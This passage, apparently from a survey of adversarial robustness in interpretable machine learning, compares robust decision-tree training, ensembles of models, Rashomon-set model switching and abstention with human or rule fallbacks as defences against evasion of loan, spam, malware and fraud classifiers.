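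Next, the right-hand leaf is split on a feature that the attacker can't change. The best scores for the two new leaves appear to be 1 and 2. But with those scores, pushing the third example across would give it a score of 1, which is closer to its correct score than before. The attacker now does more damage by leaving it where it is, with a score of −1.5, and the loss under attack rises slightly, to 3.75. The paper's training method, TREANT, adds a constraint that stops new leaves from making a different attack more effective. It sets the new scores to 1.5 and 2, and the loss under attack falls to 3.

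TREANT also describes the attacker more realistically than a single distance limit does. The defender lists the possible changes, assigns each a number of units, and limits the attacker's total to a budget. In the census data, for example, claiming up to $2,000 more in capital gains uses 50 units, claiming up to four more working hours a week uses 100, and the largest budget is 120.

Calzavara and colleagues compared forests of TREANT trees with boosted trees trained by Chen and colleagues' rule and with adversarial boosting, a method of Kantchelian and colleagues that adds evading examples to the training data. These are the accuracies against the strongest attacker, when training had anticipated the same budget:

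| Dataset | Giving everyone the most common answer | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues' rule | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 75% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Wine quality | 63% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 72.8% |
| Credit card default | 78% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 80.9% |

TREANT did best on all three, but on the credit data it was only about three points better than a model that ignores its input. The other two methods did no better than that model. The comparison also favours TREANT somewhat, because Chen and colleagues designed their rule for an attacker who can move every feature by the same amount. One permitted change to the credit data shortens a payment delay by a month. A cardholder who actually pays a month sooner may be a better risk, but the altered record still counts as an attack.

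Both methods still choose one split at a time, so they can miss splits that are useful only in combination. Suppose a bank's good customers have either high incomes and high debts or low incomes and low debts. Neither feature is useful alone, so a method that looks one step ahead has no reason to make the first split. Vos and Verwer instead have a solver choose all the conditions in a tree together. They count an example as an error if the attacker can reach any leaf with the wrong label. A borrower who can move a debt ratio of 0.39 by 0.03 can reach leaves on both sides of a split at 0.40. Counting errors this way turns the contest between trainer and attacker into a single minimisation problem.

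On six of the eight datasets, the solver found a tree of depth two, the same depth as the loan tree, and proved that no other tree of that depth would be more accurate under attack. The solver's running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Its trees were only a little better than those from existing one-step methods, which suggests that the quicker methods are usually good enough.

### What robust training costs

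In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared eight ways of training tree ensembles. For each dataset, they looked for an L-infinity budget at which attacks succeed on about a tenth of the inputs that an ordinary forest classifies correctly. The table shows median accuracy before and after attack for four of the methods. Groot is a fast worst-case splitting rule that Vos and Verwer developed earlier.

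| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Groot forest | TREANT forest | Robust boosted stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine varieties | 97% → 86% | 97% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 94% → 83% |
| Ionosphere | 92% → 83% | 94% → 92% | 91% → 88% | 92% → 90% |
| German credit | 73% → 70% | 70% → 69% | 69% → 66% | 73% → 72% |
| Census income | 85% → 84% | 85% → 84% | out of time | 85% → 85% |
| Malware | 58% → 41% | 59% → 58% | out of time | 60% → 60% |
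| Payment fraud | 77% → 10% | 77% → 76% | out of time | 78% → 78% |
| Training time (seconds) | 0.04–0.6 | 0.4–3.2 | 539–2,905 | 11–2,823 |

Robust training made a large difference on the malware and fraud data and little or no difference on the wine, credit and census data. The fraud result is odd because, at the budget used, the ordinary forest should have lost about a tenth of its correct answers, but it lost most of them. Forests trained with Chen and colleagues' rule did about as well as the Groot forests and took between 0.15 and 4 seconds to train. TREANT took up to 48 minutes on datasets of at most 1,000 records. On the three larger datasets, it could not finish tuning, training and checking within 48 hours.

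The boosted stumps, which are trees with a single condition, are the most relevant to readable models because their sum is an additive model. They were at least as accurate under attack as the ordinary forest on five of the six datasets, and they had or tied for the highest accuracy in the table on four.

Checking the robustness of the Groot forests and those trained with Chen and colleagues' rule took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, and anyone tuning a model for robustness has to check every version. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can score well under attack by mostly predicting the larger class, and they suspect that some of their boosted trees did this on the fraud data.

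### Spreading the weights

Linear models have no splits to choose, so they need a different kind of training. In 2017, Demontis and colleagues trained a linear Android malware detector with a cap on the size of every weight. The cap was meant to counter the easiest attack, which is to add the few harmless features with the largest negative weights. It makes the detector rely on many features, like model A in the earlier example. The capped detector was much harder to evade and only slightly worse at detecting unaltered malware.

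Defending a model by keeping all its weights small makes it harder to read, because it then needs many weights to classify accurately and can't be a five-line scorecard. A bank with a scorecard that short has to rely on checking the five entries instead, but a company scanning thousands of apps can't do such checks by hand.

### Can a tree be both small and robust?

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* examines when a classifier can be both interpretable and robust. It defines data as r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart under the L-infinity distance. An accurate and robust classifier exists for such data, because examples with different labels cannot meet if each moves by less than r, but that classifier may not be a small tree.

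The paper's counterexample has d features that are each 1 or −1, with a label that depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Any two examples with different labels differ by 2 in at least one feature, so the classes are well separated. A tree still has to test nearly every feature to learn anything. To reach an accuracy of 50% plus γ, it needs a size of at least

γ · 2^d

With 30 features, a tree that is right 60% of the time needs a size of more than 100 million.

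A stronger assumption avoids this problem. Suppose that some weighted sum of the features, with absolute weights adding up to 1, is at least γ for every positive example and at most −γ for every negative one. The paper proves that, however one weights the examples, some condition on a single feature then beats chance by nearly γ/2. Boosting by majority, a known procedure, can combine such conditions into a scorecard. Each condition that holds earns one point, and the scorecard classifies an example as positive if at least half of the conditions hold. The number of conditions needed grows with 1/γ² but doesn't depend on the number of features.

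To make the scorecard robust, the method lowers every feature of each positive training example by a fixed amount τ and raises every feature of each negative one by τ. The resulting scorecard is monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score. If it labels a lowered positive example correctly, it also correctly labels every version of the original within τ, because each of those is at least as high in every feature. Checking one altered example therefore covers every attack within τ of the original.

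The paper tested the method on 13 datasets. On six of them, all the features are yes-or-no items, for which the L-infinity distance reveals nothing. These are five of the others, with the average number of conditions, the accuracy and the average evasion distance:

| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Chen and colleagues' robust tree | Robust scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 20 conditions, 76%, 0.23 | 14 conditions, 79%, 0.31 | 10 conditions, 82%, 0.32 |
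| Ionosphere | 11 conditions, 89%, 0.15 | 9 conditions, 92%, 0.25 | 7 conditions, 86%, 0.28 |
| Breast cancer | 15 conditions, 94%, 0.23 | 7 conditions, 94%, 0.29 | 11 conditions, 96%, 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 31 conditions, 74%, 0.08 | 28 conditions, 73%, 0.08 | 2 conditions, 65%, 0.15 |
| Spam | 154 conditions, 92%, 0.00 | 72 conditions, 87%, 0.04 | 6 conditions, 79%, 0.05 |

On the heart data, the scorecard was smaller, more accurate and harder to evade than the ordinary tree. On the diabetes data, it was no more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. On the spam data, it was 13 points less accurate, with a small gain in distance. The robust trees were smaller than the ordinary ones on all five datasets, so training for robustness can make a tree easier to read.

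The theorem explains little of this, because real data only approximately satisfy its assumption. To separate the diabetes records with a weighted sum, the researchers had to remove 23% of them, and the remaining margin γ was 0.0008. That makes 1/γ² about 1.6 million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a short scorecard. The guarantee is stronger for credit records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. After the researchers removed 30% of those records, the margin was 0.33, which makes 1/γ² about 9.

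### Hardening against the wrong change

Training a classifier against one kind of attack can make another kind easier. Kantchelian and colleagues found this when they tried to harden boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Before adding each tree, they looked for the most damaging way to change up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images. They then trained the new tree on both the original and altered images. They chose 28 because it is the length of the image's diagonal, and changing that few pixels can't turn a 2 into a 6.

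After 1,000 rounds, the hardened model made slightly fewer errors on ordinary digits than the original boosted trees, 0.20% compared with 0.25%. It was harder to evade than any of the seven models in the comparison when measured by the number of pixels an attacker has to change. But under the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, it was significantly easier to evade than the original trees, which were already among the most fragile models. The hardened model's trees also had to be deeper, with up to six conditions on a path instead of four, to keep the error rate acceptable.

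Chen and colleagues suggest that the method failed under these distances because each tree trains only on attacks against the trees before it. The earliest trees never train on the later attacks and remain in the final model as weak points. Their own rule applies to every split from the first tree onwards. On the same digits, it raised the average L-infinity evasion distance from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. In their tests on single trees, training against L-infinity changes also increased the L1 and L2 evasion distances.

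## Do ensembles make evasion harder?

Defenders who can't make any single model hard enough to evade can combine several, hoping that an input that fools one won't fool the rest. Attackers easily evade random forests and boosted trees, which already combine many models, but those models are all trees trained in much the same way. Models of different kinds might have different weaknesses. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), a paper on malware detection, combines a random forest with logistic regression because each should make up for the other's weaknesses: the forest captures interactions between features but may overfit to frequent patterns, while logistic regression copes well with many sparse features but assumes a flat boundary.

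### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose an attack fools each of three models with probability p, independently of the other two. It beats a majority vote if it fools two of the models or all three, which has the probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A stricter ensemble accepts an input as harmless only if all three models do. The attack then succeeds with probability p³.

| Attack fools each model | Attack beats a majority vote | Attack beats the stricter rule |
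|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% |

A majority vote helps against weak attacks but makes strong ones more successful, and adding voters strengthens both effects. With 101 independent models, an attack that fools each model 40% of the time would fool the majority about 2% of the time, but one that fools each model 60% of the time would fool the majority about 98% of the time.

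Flagging an input whenever any model in the ensemble flags it reduces evasion but raises more false alarms. If each of three models wrongly flags 2% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, the ensemble wrongly flags 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, of them. A single model would also be harder to evade if its operator lowered the threshold until it flagged 6% of harmless inputs, so a fair test compares the ensemble with a single model at the same false-alarm rate.

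All these figures assume that the models fail independently. If the three models always fail on the same inputs, an attack that fools each of them 40% of the time also fools both kinds of ensemble 40% of the time. A vote can even do worse than its members. Suppose that out of 100 altered inputs, 20 fool only models A and B, 20 fool only B and C, and 20 fool only A and C. Each model gets 40 inputs wrong, but the vote gets 60 wrong.

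*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Hsu and colleagues, includes a formula for votes whose members tend to fail together. Let ρ be the largest correlation between any two models' failures, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always coincide. If p is below one half, the upper limit on the attack's success rate approaches the following value as the number of models grows:

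p(1 − p)ρ ÷ (p(1 − p)ρ + (½ − p)²)

If an attack fools each model 20% of the time, the upper limit on its success rate against the ensemble is about 8% at a correlation of 0.05 and 35% at a correlation of 0.3, however many models vote. The true success rate may be lower, but at a correlation of 0.3 the formula no longer guarantees any improvement on a single model.

### Why models fail together

Models trained on the same records tend to learn the same useful features. A bank's scorecard, decision tree and neural network will probably all rely on the debt ratio because it predicts repayment, so an applicant who hides a debt pushes all three towards approval. Training the models on different records doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, shows two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of images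 to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They learned similar weights and therefore had similar adversarial examples.

Different types of model share weaknesses too. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, 44% of the examples made to fool logistic regression also fooled an ensemble. The same examples fooled the decision tree 87% of the time and the deep network about 6% of the time, so a defender facing this attack would have been better off using the network alone. On tabular data, Djilani and colleagues found that attacks on foundation models transferred to random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent to other deep networks. A defender who pairs a foundation model with boosted trees therefore can't count on the trees to catch what the foundation model misses.

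### Attacking the combined score

Transfer attacks succeed against ensembles without being designed for them. An adaptive attacker can also target the ensemble's combined output, which is especially easy if the ensemble averages the scores of linear models.

Take two spam filters that flag an email when the score is above zero. One has the score 2a − 1.5, where a is the rate of words about money, and the other has the score 3.5 − 2b, where b is the rate of words about work. An email with a = 1.0 and b = 1.5 scores 0.5 on both. The average of the two scores is

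a − b + 1

The averaged filter is another linear classifier, so the distance formulas for linear classifiers apply to it exactly. It also gives the email a score of 0.5. A spammer who changes only one of the two rates must change it by 0.5 to reach the boundary, twice as much as against either filter alone. But a spammer who changes both rates needs to shift each by only 0.25, no more than before. Averaging spreads the weight over more features, and a defender could get the same effect by training one linear model with evenly spread weights.

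A majority vote of linear models isn't linear, and neither is an average of their probabilities. Attackers can still target such ensembles directly. He, Wei and colleagues showed this for image networks in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), where they attacked three defences that combine several weaker ones.

One defence, feature squeezing, runs the same network on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a blurred copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Another combines a network that recognises all ten digits with 20 specialist networks that each recognise only some of them. The third, which He and colleagues assembled themselves, combines three separately published detectors of adversarial examples and, like the stricter rule above, rejects an image if any of them flags it.

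The attack on the specialists searched for a small change that moved every relevant network towards the same wrong digit. To beat the detectors, He and colleagues treated "adversarial" as an extra class and searched for an image that would be put in the wrong class but not in the adversarial one. Each attack succeeded on all the test images for which the paper gives a success rate. The table shows the average L2 size of the changes.

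| Defence and images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists, digits | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, photographs | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

The combinations did force the attacker to make larger changes, in one case more than three times as large, but most of that gain came from reducing the colours. Adding the blurred copy increased the change needed on digits by only 23%, and on photographs the combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone. He and colleagues judged all the changes small, and those to the photographs imperceptible.

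They attribute the third result to transfer. Examples made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time. One detector missed more than 90% of the examples made to fool each of the others, so it added very little to the ensemble.

The attack on feature squeezing also shows how to attack an ensemble member that has no gradient. Reducing the colours rounds the pixel values, which removes the gradient. He et al. followed the network's gradients on the other two copies of the image, then kept only the images that also fooled the network on the rounded copy. An attacker could treat a decision tree in a mixed ensemble the same way, by following the other members' gradients and checking each candidate against the tree.

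### Mixed ensembles

An attacker can sometimes evade a mixed ensemble without fooling its tree-based model. The ensemble in *FraudBench* (2026), a fraud detection benchmark, averages the fraud probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. If an attacker gets the regression and the network down to 10% each while XGBoost stays at 90%, the average is 37%. With a threshold of 50%, the transaction goes through. The regression and the network both have usable gradients, so a gradient attack on those two may be enough.

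Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested ensembles of trees and neural networks that detect intrusions from network traffic records. Alatawi used eight attacks on one neural network to alter malicious records, then tried the altered records on 15 single detectors and three ensembles. On average, the records evaded the single detectors 56% of the time. They evaded a majority vote 60% of the time, an average of the members' probabilities 55%, and a model trained to combine the members' outputs 52%. However, the paper's abstract gives the average for single detectors as 41%, and by that figure all three ensembles were easier to evade than the average single detector.

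Combining models helped against weak attacks but made strong ones slightly more successful, which fits the voting arithmetic. Records altered by projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method evaded the typical single detector more than 80% of the time and the ensembles up to 98% and 95% of the time, respectively. The two attacks that did worst against single detectors evaded the ensembles only 13% and 9% of the time.

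These ensembles consisted mostly of tree-based models. Alatawi chose the nine members for their accuracy on unaltered traffic, which excluded every linear model. Seven of the nine were decision trees or tree ensembles, so trees alone could decide a majority vote. The other two were neural networks, one of which was the surrogate that the attacks had targeted. The ensemble in *AMDS* (2026), another intrusion detector, includes logistic regression, but four of its six members are trees or tree ensembles.

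Training on altered records helped far more than voting. Alatawi scored detectors on an index from 0 to 1 that rises with accuracy and falls with evasion. The three ensembles averaged 0.74. A single boosted-tree model trained to recognise altered records as a separate class scored 0.95, and an ensemble of such models scored 0.98, with an evasion rate of 3%. But the training and test records came from the same eight attacks on the same network, so the model may have learned to spot traces that a different attack would not leave. None of the attacks targeted the ensembles, and the altered records didn't have to correspond to possible network traffic. The study is good evidence that combining models gives little protection against transfer attacks, but it can't show how well a balanced mix of linear models, trees and networks would resist an adaptive attack.

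### Switching models after an attack

An organisation can also keep most of its models in reserve. Hsu and colleagues propose that it draw on a Rashomon set, the collection of near-best models, and switch to another member of the set when it notices an attack. Switching is faster than training a new model.

The replacement helps only if it disagrees with the attacked model on the altered inputs. For any two classifiers f and g, tested on the same altered inputs,

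|error of f − error of g| ≤ share of inputs on which f and g disagree

If an attack raises the current model's error to 70% and the replacement disagrees with it on 20% of the altered inputs, the replacement's error is at least 50%. The replacement must disagree with the current model to have a lower error, but disagreement doesn't guarantee this, because the replacement may be wrong where the current model is right.

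For linear models, Hsu and colleagues measure disagreement by the angle θ between the weight vectors. If an attack with an L2 budget η targets one model, it moves the score of another model with weights w towards the wrong side by

η · ‖w‖ · cos θ

where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of w. The attack has its full effect on a model whose weights point in the same direction, half the effect at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees. The two spam filters above are at right angles, since one uses only words about money and the other only words about work. A spammer who has learned to evade the first filter by changing a hasn't affected the score of the second at all. Two models that differ only in their thresholds have an angle of zero, so switching between them gives no protection of this kind.

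Hsu and colleagues tested switching on six datasets, including the COMPAS and FICO records described earlier. For each, they listed between about 100,000 and 1.5 million small decision trees that were nearly as accurate as the best one. They attacked the best tree and ran the altered records through all the others. On every dataset, trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary records tended to be more accurate on the altered ones. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four of the six. The paper gives an attack budget of 0.1 per feature, but the trees read only yes-or-no columns, so the size of the attack is unclear.

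The benefit was smaller for ten concept-based image classifiers built on the same pretrained network. An attack on one cut its accuracy from 97% to 44% and the average accuracy of the other nine to 62%. Switching to one of the others would recover 18 percentage points on average, but two-thirds of the accuracy loss would remain.

Switching also depends on noticing the attack and choosing a good replacement. In some of their tests, Hsu and colleagues judged a group of trees by the tree that did best on the altered records, but a defender may not know in advance which tree that is. The attacker can also attack the replacement. Keeping small trees in reserve gives the defender time, but changing one entry per record is enough to break nearly any tree the attacker has learned.

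An attacker who knows several of the trees can try to fool them all at once. Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to ten trees, chosen to disagree as much as possible, on samples of 100 records. As they added trees, the attack did less damage to each one, because fewer changes worked against all of them. This is some evidence that diversity helps even against an attacker who knows about it. However, if the ten trees decide by majority vote, the attacker has to fool only six.

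Hsu and colleagues also count the computation needed for an attack as an advantage for the defender. Their method checked every combination of the trees' regions, and they know of no efficient way to attack several trees at once. But an attacker could adapt the integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues wrote for tree ensembles by adding one constraint for each tree, requiring its leaf to have the wrong label. That program was usually fast on ensembles far larger than ten small trees.

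### Choosing models at random

A defender can change models with every query instead of waiting for an attack. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train many classifiers on different subsets of the features, favouring features that are important to the original model and robust to random noise. A random selection of these classifiers answers each query. An attacker who sees only labels then has trouble tracing the decision boundary, because the same input may get different answers.

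Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues report significant gains in robustness on artificial datasets, but they measure robustness by the number of queries an attacker needs. We can infer little about evasion distance from that number. An attacker can also repeat a query and take the most common answer, or submit the same input several times. If a spam email gets past a random selection of filters 30% of the time, a spammer who sends it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one copy through.

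### What a set of models reveals

Using many different models can also expose the training data. A small tree reveals little about its training records because it contains only a few conditions, but several trees that divide the same records in different ways reveal more. Hsu and colleagues tested this with a program that reconstructs training records from a set of trees. They trained on 100 records at a time and released up to 200 trees. The reconstruction was more accurate when the trees differed from one another than when they all resembled the best tree, so the diversity that helped against attacks also made the data easier to recover.

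Keeping the trees small didn't prevent this. When Hsu and colleagues released only one tree, the smallest leaked less about its training data than the largest, but as they released more, the small trees came to leak more than the large ones. The training sets were tiny, and a larger one, such as a bank's records on a million customers, would be harder to attack. Hsu and colleagues also expect the released trees to reveal little about whether a particular person's record was in a large training set.

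One proposal is for organisations to keep a diverse set of models internally and disclose only a few. This limits what attackers learn, but it gives up some of the openness that leads people to choose interpretable models. The secrecy may also not last, because attackers can copy a small model by querying it, and each time the organisation switches models, they can copy the new one too.

### Is an ensemble of readable models still readable?

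A vote of three scorecards with five lines each is still easy to follow, because the reader just adds up three totals and counts the votes. Three decision trees with eight leaves each are also easy to follow one at a time, but a single tree that gives the same answers as their vote may need up to 512 leaves (8³).

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study a different kind of readability, namely how hard it is for a computer to explain a decision. One kind of explanation they consider is the smallest number of features that must change to flip the label, which is also the L0 evasion distance. This number can be found quickly for a single decision tree or linear model, but the problem is NP-complete for a weighted or majority vote of such models. It stays hard even when each member is very small, because the difficulty comes from combining them.

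An ensemble of trees is easier to check if it has fewer members. With three trees of eight leaves each, a computer has to try at most 512 combinations of leaves. Using fewer members doesn't help in general if they are linear, because two linear models are enough to make the problem hard, even in an ensemble that also contains other kinds of model. The proof uses the puzzle of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact target. One linear model can test whether the sum is at least the target and another whether it is at most the target, so finding an input that satisfies both solves the puzzle. But the puzzle is easy when the numbers are small, so two scorecards with small whole-number points are still easy to check.

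Combining neural networks doesn't make them harder to explain by this measure, because an ensemble of networks is equivalent to one larger network, and a single network is already hard to explain. Simple models do become harder to explain when combined, so a bank that uses several trees or scorecards together may no longer be able to compute exact evasion distances quickly. This hinders an attacker less than the bank, because a change slightly larger than necessary still gets the loan approved.

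## Does falling back to rules or people at low confidence stop evasion?

A classifier can decline to decide (abstain), usually when its confidence is below a threshold, and leave the case to a fallback such as fixed rules, another model or a person. An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary produces a low-confidence answer, so abstention catches it. But attackers who know about the threshold have reason to keep changing the input until the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer exceeds it.

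### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow introduced abstention in 1957, in work on character recognition. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) also credits Chow with deriving the best rule for when to abstain. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the positive label is right with probability p, answering "positive" has an expected cost of 1 − p and answering "negative" an expected cost of p. The classifier should abstain when both are higher than c, which gives this rule:

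| Probability that the positive label is right | Decision |
|---|---|
| Above 1 − c | Positive |
| From c to 1 − c | Abstain |
| Below c | Negative |

With c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" only if p is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it then makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%. If a bank loses $1,000 on an average wrong decision and pays a loan officer $100 to review an application, c is 0.1, so a person should decide whenever the model is less than 90% confident.

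Chow's rule is optimal only if the probability estimates are correct. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that it performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors. Attackers cause such errors on purpose. Hiding a debt doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay, but it raises the model's estimate, and Chow's rule uses that estimate without correcting it.

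### Where the advice comes from

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, advise that a secure system should have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. The system might switch "from statistical to rule-based procedure" or ask a human operator before continuing. This advice directly follows a paragraph on resilience to attack. The final guidelines of 2019 kept it and include a checklist question on whether a developer's fallback plan is sufficient for adversarial attacks. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and they don't explain how a system would detect an attack.

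The EU's AI Act is binding, but it treats fallbacks and attacks separately. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in high-risk systems, and allows "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to handle them. Paragraph 5 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, but doesn't mention fallbacks. The article doesn't require a system to switch to rules.

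These requirements don't apply yet because an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would spell out the requirements are also unfinished. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions themselves and hope to inform those standards.

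Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a stricter view in a non-binding guide, concluding that a system must be ready to stop in a controlled way whenever its robustness can't be guaranteed (AESIA, 2025). But the recital it quotes from the Act mentions such a mechanism only as an example. Stopping also causes problems for some classifiers. A spam filter that stops has to either deliver all mail or hold all of it.

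The advice closest to Chow's rule is a Microsoft design pattern for AI products. The designer chooses a confidence threshold at which failure becomes more likely or more serious. When the system's confidence falls to that threshold, an earlier technology, a simpler version of the model or a person takes over. Microsoft warns that the fallback may come too late or fail to solve the problem, and that people may not realise they have to take over. The pattern is meant for systems that are genuinely uncertain, and Microsoft's page on it doesn't discuss attackers.

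### Confident errors

Take a logistic regression whose weights have an L2 norm of 1 and an input with a score of 0.4. By the distance formula for linear classifiers, an L2 change of 0.4 takes the input to the boundary. If the model abstains below 90% confidence, the attacker has to go further, until the score, which is the logarithm of the odds, reaches this value on the wrong side:

log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2

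The required change is now 0.4 + 2.2 = 2.6, which looks like a large gain. But suppose another model's weights and constant are all ten times as large.

| | First model | Weights ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the input | 0.4 | 4 |
| Confidence before the attack | 60% | 98% |
| L2 change needed to reach the boundary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 change needed for a 90% confident error | 2.6 | 0.62 |

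The two models have the same boundary and differ only in how quickly confidence rises with distance from it. A threshold of t adds

log(t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ ‖w‖

to the change an attacker needs, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. The larger the weights, the less protection the same threshold gives. If a linear boundary separates the training data perfectly, training without a penalty on the weights keeps increasing them for as long as it runs.

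The figure of 2.6 is also misleading because the first model is only 60% confident about the unaltered input, so it abstains even without an attack. On a linear model with the same threshold for both labels, the abstention zone extends equally far on each side of the boundary. An input that the model normally answers starts outside this zone, so the extra distance the attacker has to cover on the other side is smaller than the original distance to the boundary. Abstention therefore always less than doubles the evasion distance of such an input.

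A defender can widen the zone by raising the threshold, but this sends more honest inputs to the fallback. The second model would need a threshold of about 99.99999997% to match the first model's zone, and it would then abstain on exactly the same inputs. A fair comparison between two models therefore has to match their rates of abstention on honest inputs, not their thresholds.

Decision trees have no zone of low confidence around their boundaries. A tree's confidence is usually the share of a leaf's training examples that have the leaf's label, so it is the same everywhere in the leaf. Suppose the small loan tree is 77% confident when it refuses the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 42 thousand, and 97% confident when it approves applicants in the leaf for lower debt ratios. With a 90% threshold, the honest application goes to a loan officer. If the applicant reports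 a ratio of 0.39, the tree approves the loan at 97% confidence and no officer sees it, so the applicant doesn't need a bigger lie than without the threshold.

Small leaves make this worse. A leaf that holds three training examples, all with the same label, gives 100% confidence on very little evidence. A defender can require a minimum number of examples per leaf or adjust the percentages for small samples. Either change makes the confidence better reflect the evidence, but it still won't fall gradually as an input approaches a threshold.

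### The fallback is a second target

An attacker can get a wrong decision from a classifier with a fallback either by making the classifier confidently wrong or by making it abstain on an input that the fallback then gets wrong. The system's evasion distance is the smaller of the distances for these two attacks, so increasing one doesn't help if the other is already shorter.

For the logistic model with the larger weights, the attacker can reach a confident error with a change of 0.62. Making the model abstain takes a change of only 0.18, which lowers the score from 4 to 2.2. If the fallback is a single rule about a feature that the model ignores, the attacker also has to change that feature enough to fool the rule. The table gives the combined L2 size of these two changes.

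| Change that fools the rule | Total change by way of the rule | Evasion distance of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 1.02 | 0.62 |

The evasion distance was 0.40 without any fallback, so the weakest rule makes the system easier to evade than the model alone. When the model is unsure but still leans towards the right answer, the system hands the decision to a rule that the attacker has already fooled. A stronger rule helps, but only until making the model confidently wrong takes a smaller change than evading through the rule.

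This is a problem for the advice to switch from statistics to rules. Hsu and colleagues' theorem shows that short rule lists are among the easiest classifiers to evade by changing a few entries. Fallback rules may also be old and widely known, since one of Microsoft's suggestions is to fall back to a previous technology. If a bank replaced a published scorecard with a neural network but kept the scorecard as its fallback, applicants who knew how to beat the scorecard would only have to make the network unsure.

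Fixed rules can still be useful if they don't depend on what the attacker submits. For example, if the rule is to refuse every case the model is unsure about, an attacker can get approved only by making the model confidently wrong. The rule also turns away honest applicants when the model is unsure about them, and it doesn't help against an attacker who wants to get someone else refused.

How much a human reviewer helps depends on the kind of input. A person can still correctly label a photograph whose pixels have been slightly changed, so human review can defeat that attack if the image reaches a reviewer. But a loan officer can't tell from a form alone whether a reported debt ratio of 0.39 is accurate. The officer adds protection only by checking outside evidence, such as a credit register, and a model with access to the same register would gain much of that protection.

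### Flooding the reviewers

Attackers can also try to make the model abstain. Suppose a bank receives 5,000 applications a day and its model passes 4% of them, or 200, to loan officers who can handle 250. An attacker who submits 1,000 applications designed to leave the model unsure raises the queue to 1,200, and the officers can then review only about a fifth of it properly. These applications are easy to make because they only have to leave the model unsure and don't have to fool anyone.

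The bank could let the queue grow, review each case less carefully or lower the threshold. Under Chow's rule, the bank should lower the threshold, because reviewers' time is more valuable when it is scarce. If the penalty for abstaining rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. For the logistic model with large weights, the extra change needed for a confident error then falls from 0.22 to 0.08. An attacker could therefore flood the reviewers first and then evade the model.

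A bank can limit flooding by verifying identities or charging for applications, but an email provider can't easily do either. Most research on abstention doesn't account for flooding, because it counts every abstention on an altered input as a success for the defender.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as withstanding them

A defender might look for a better signal than confidence, such as a separate detector trained to recognise altered inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know about them.

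Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect such failures. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input x at a distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε of x. A detector that rejects everything is therefore not robust, because it doesn't label x.

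Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the distance, ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

If the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search in the second step always succeeds, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input first, but that input is within ε/2 of the altered one and therefore within ε of x. The detector never gives a wrong label that close to x, so the label is correct.

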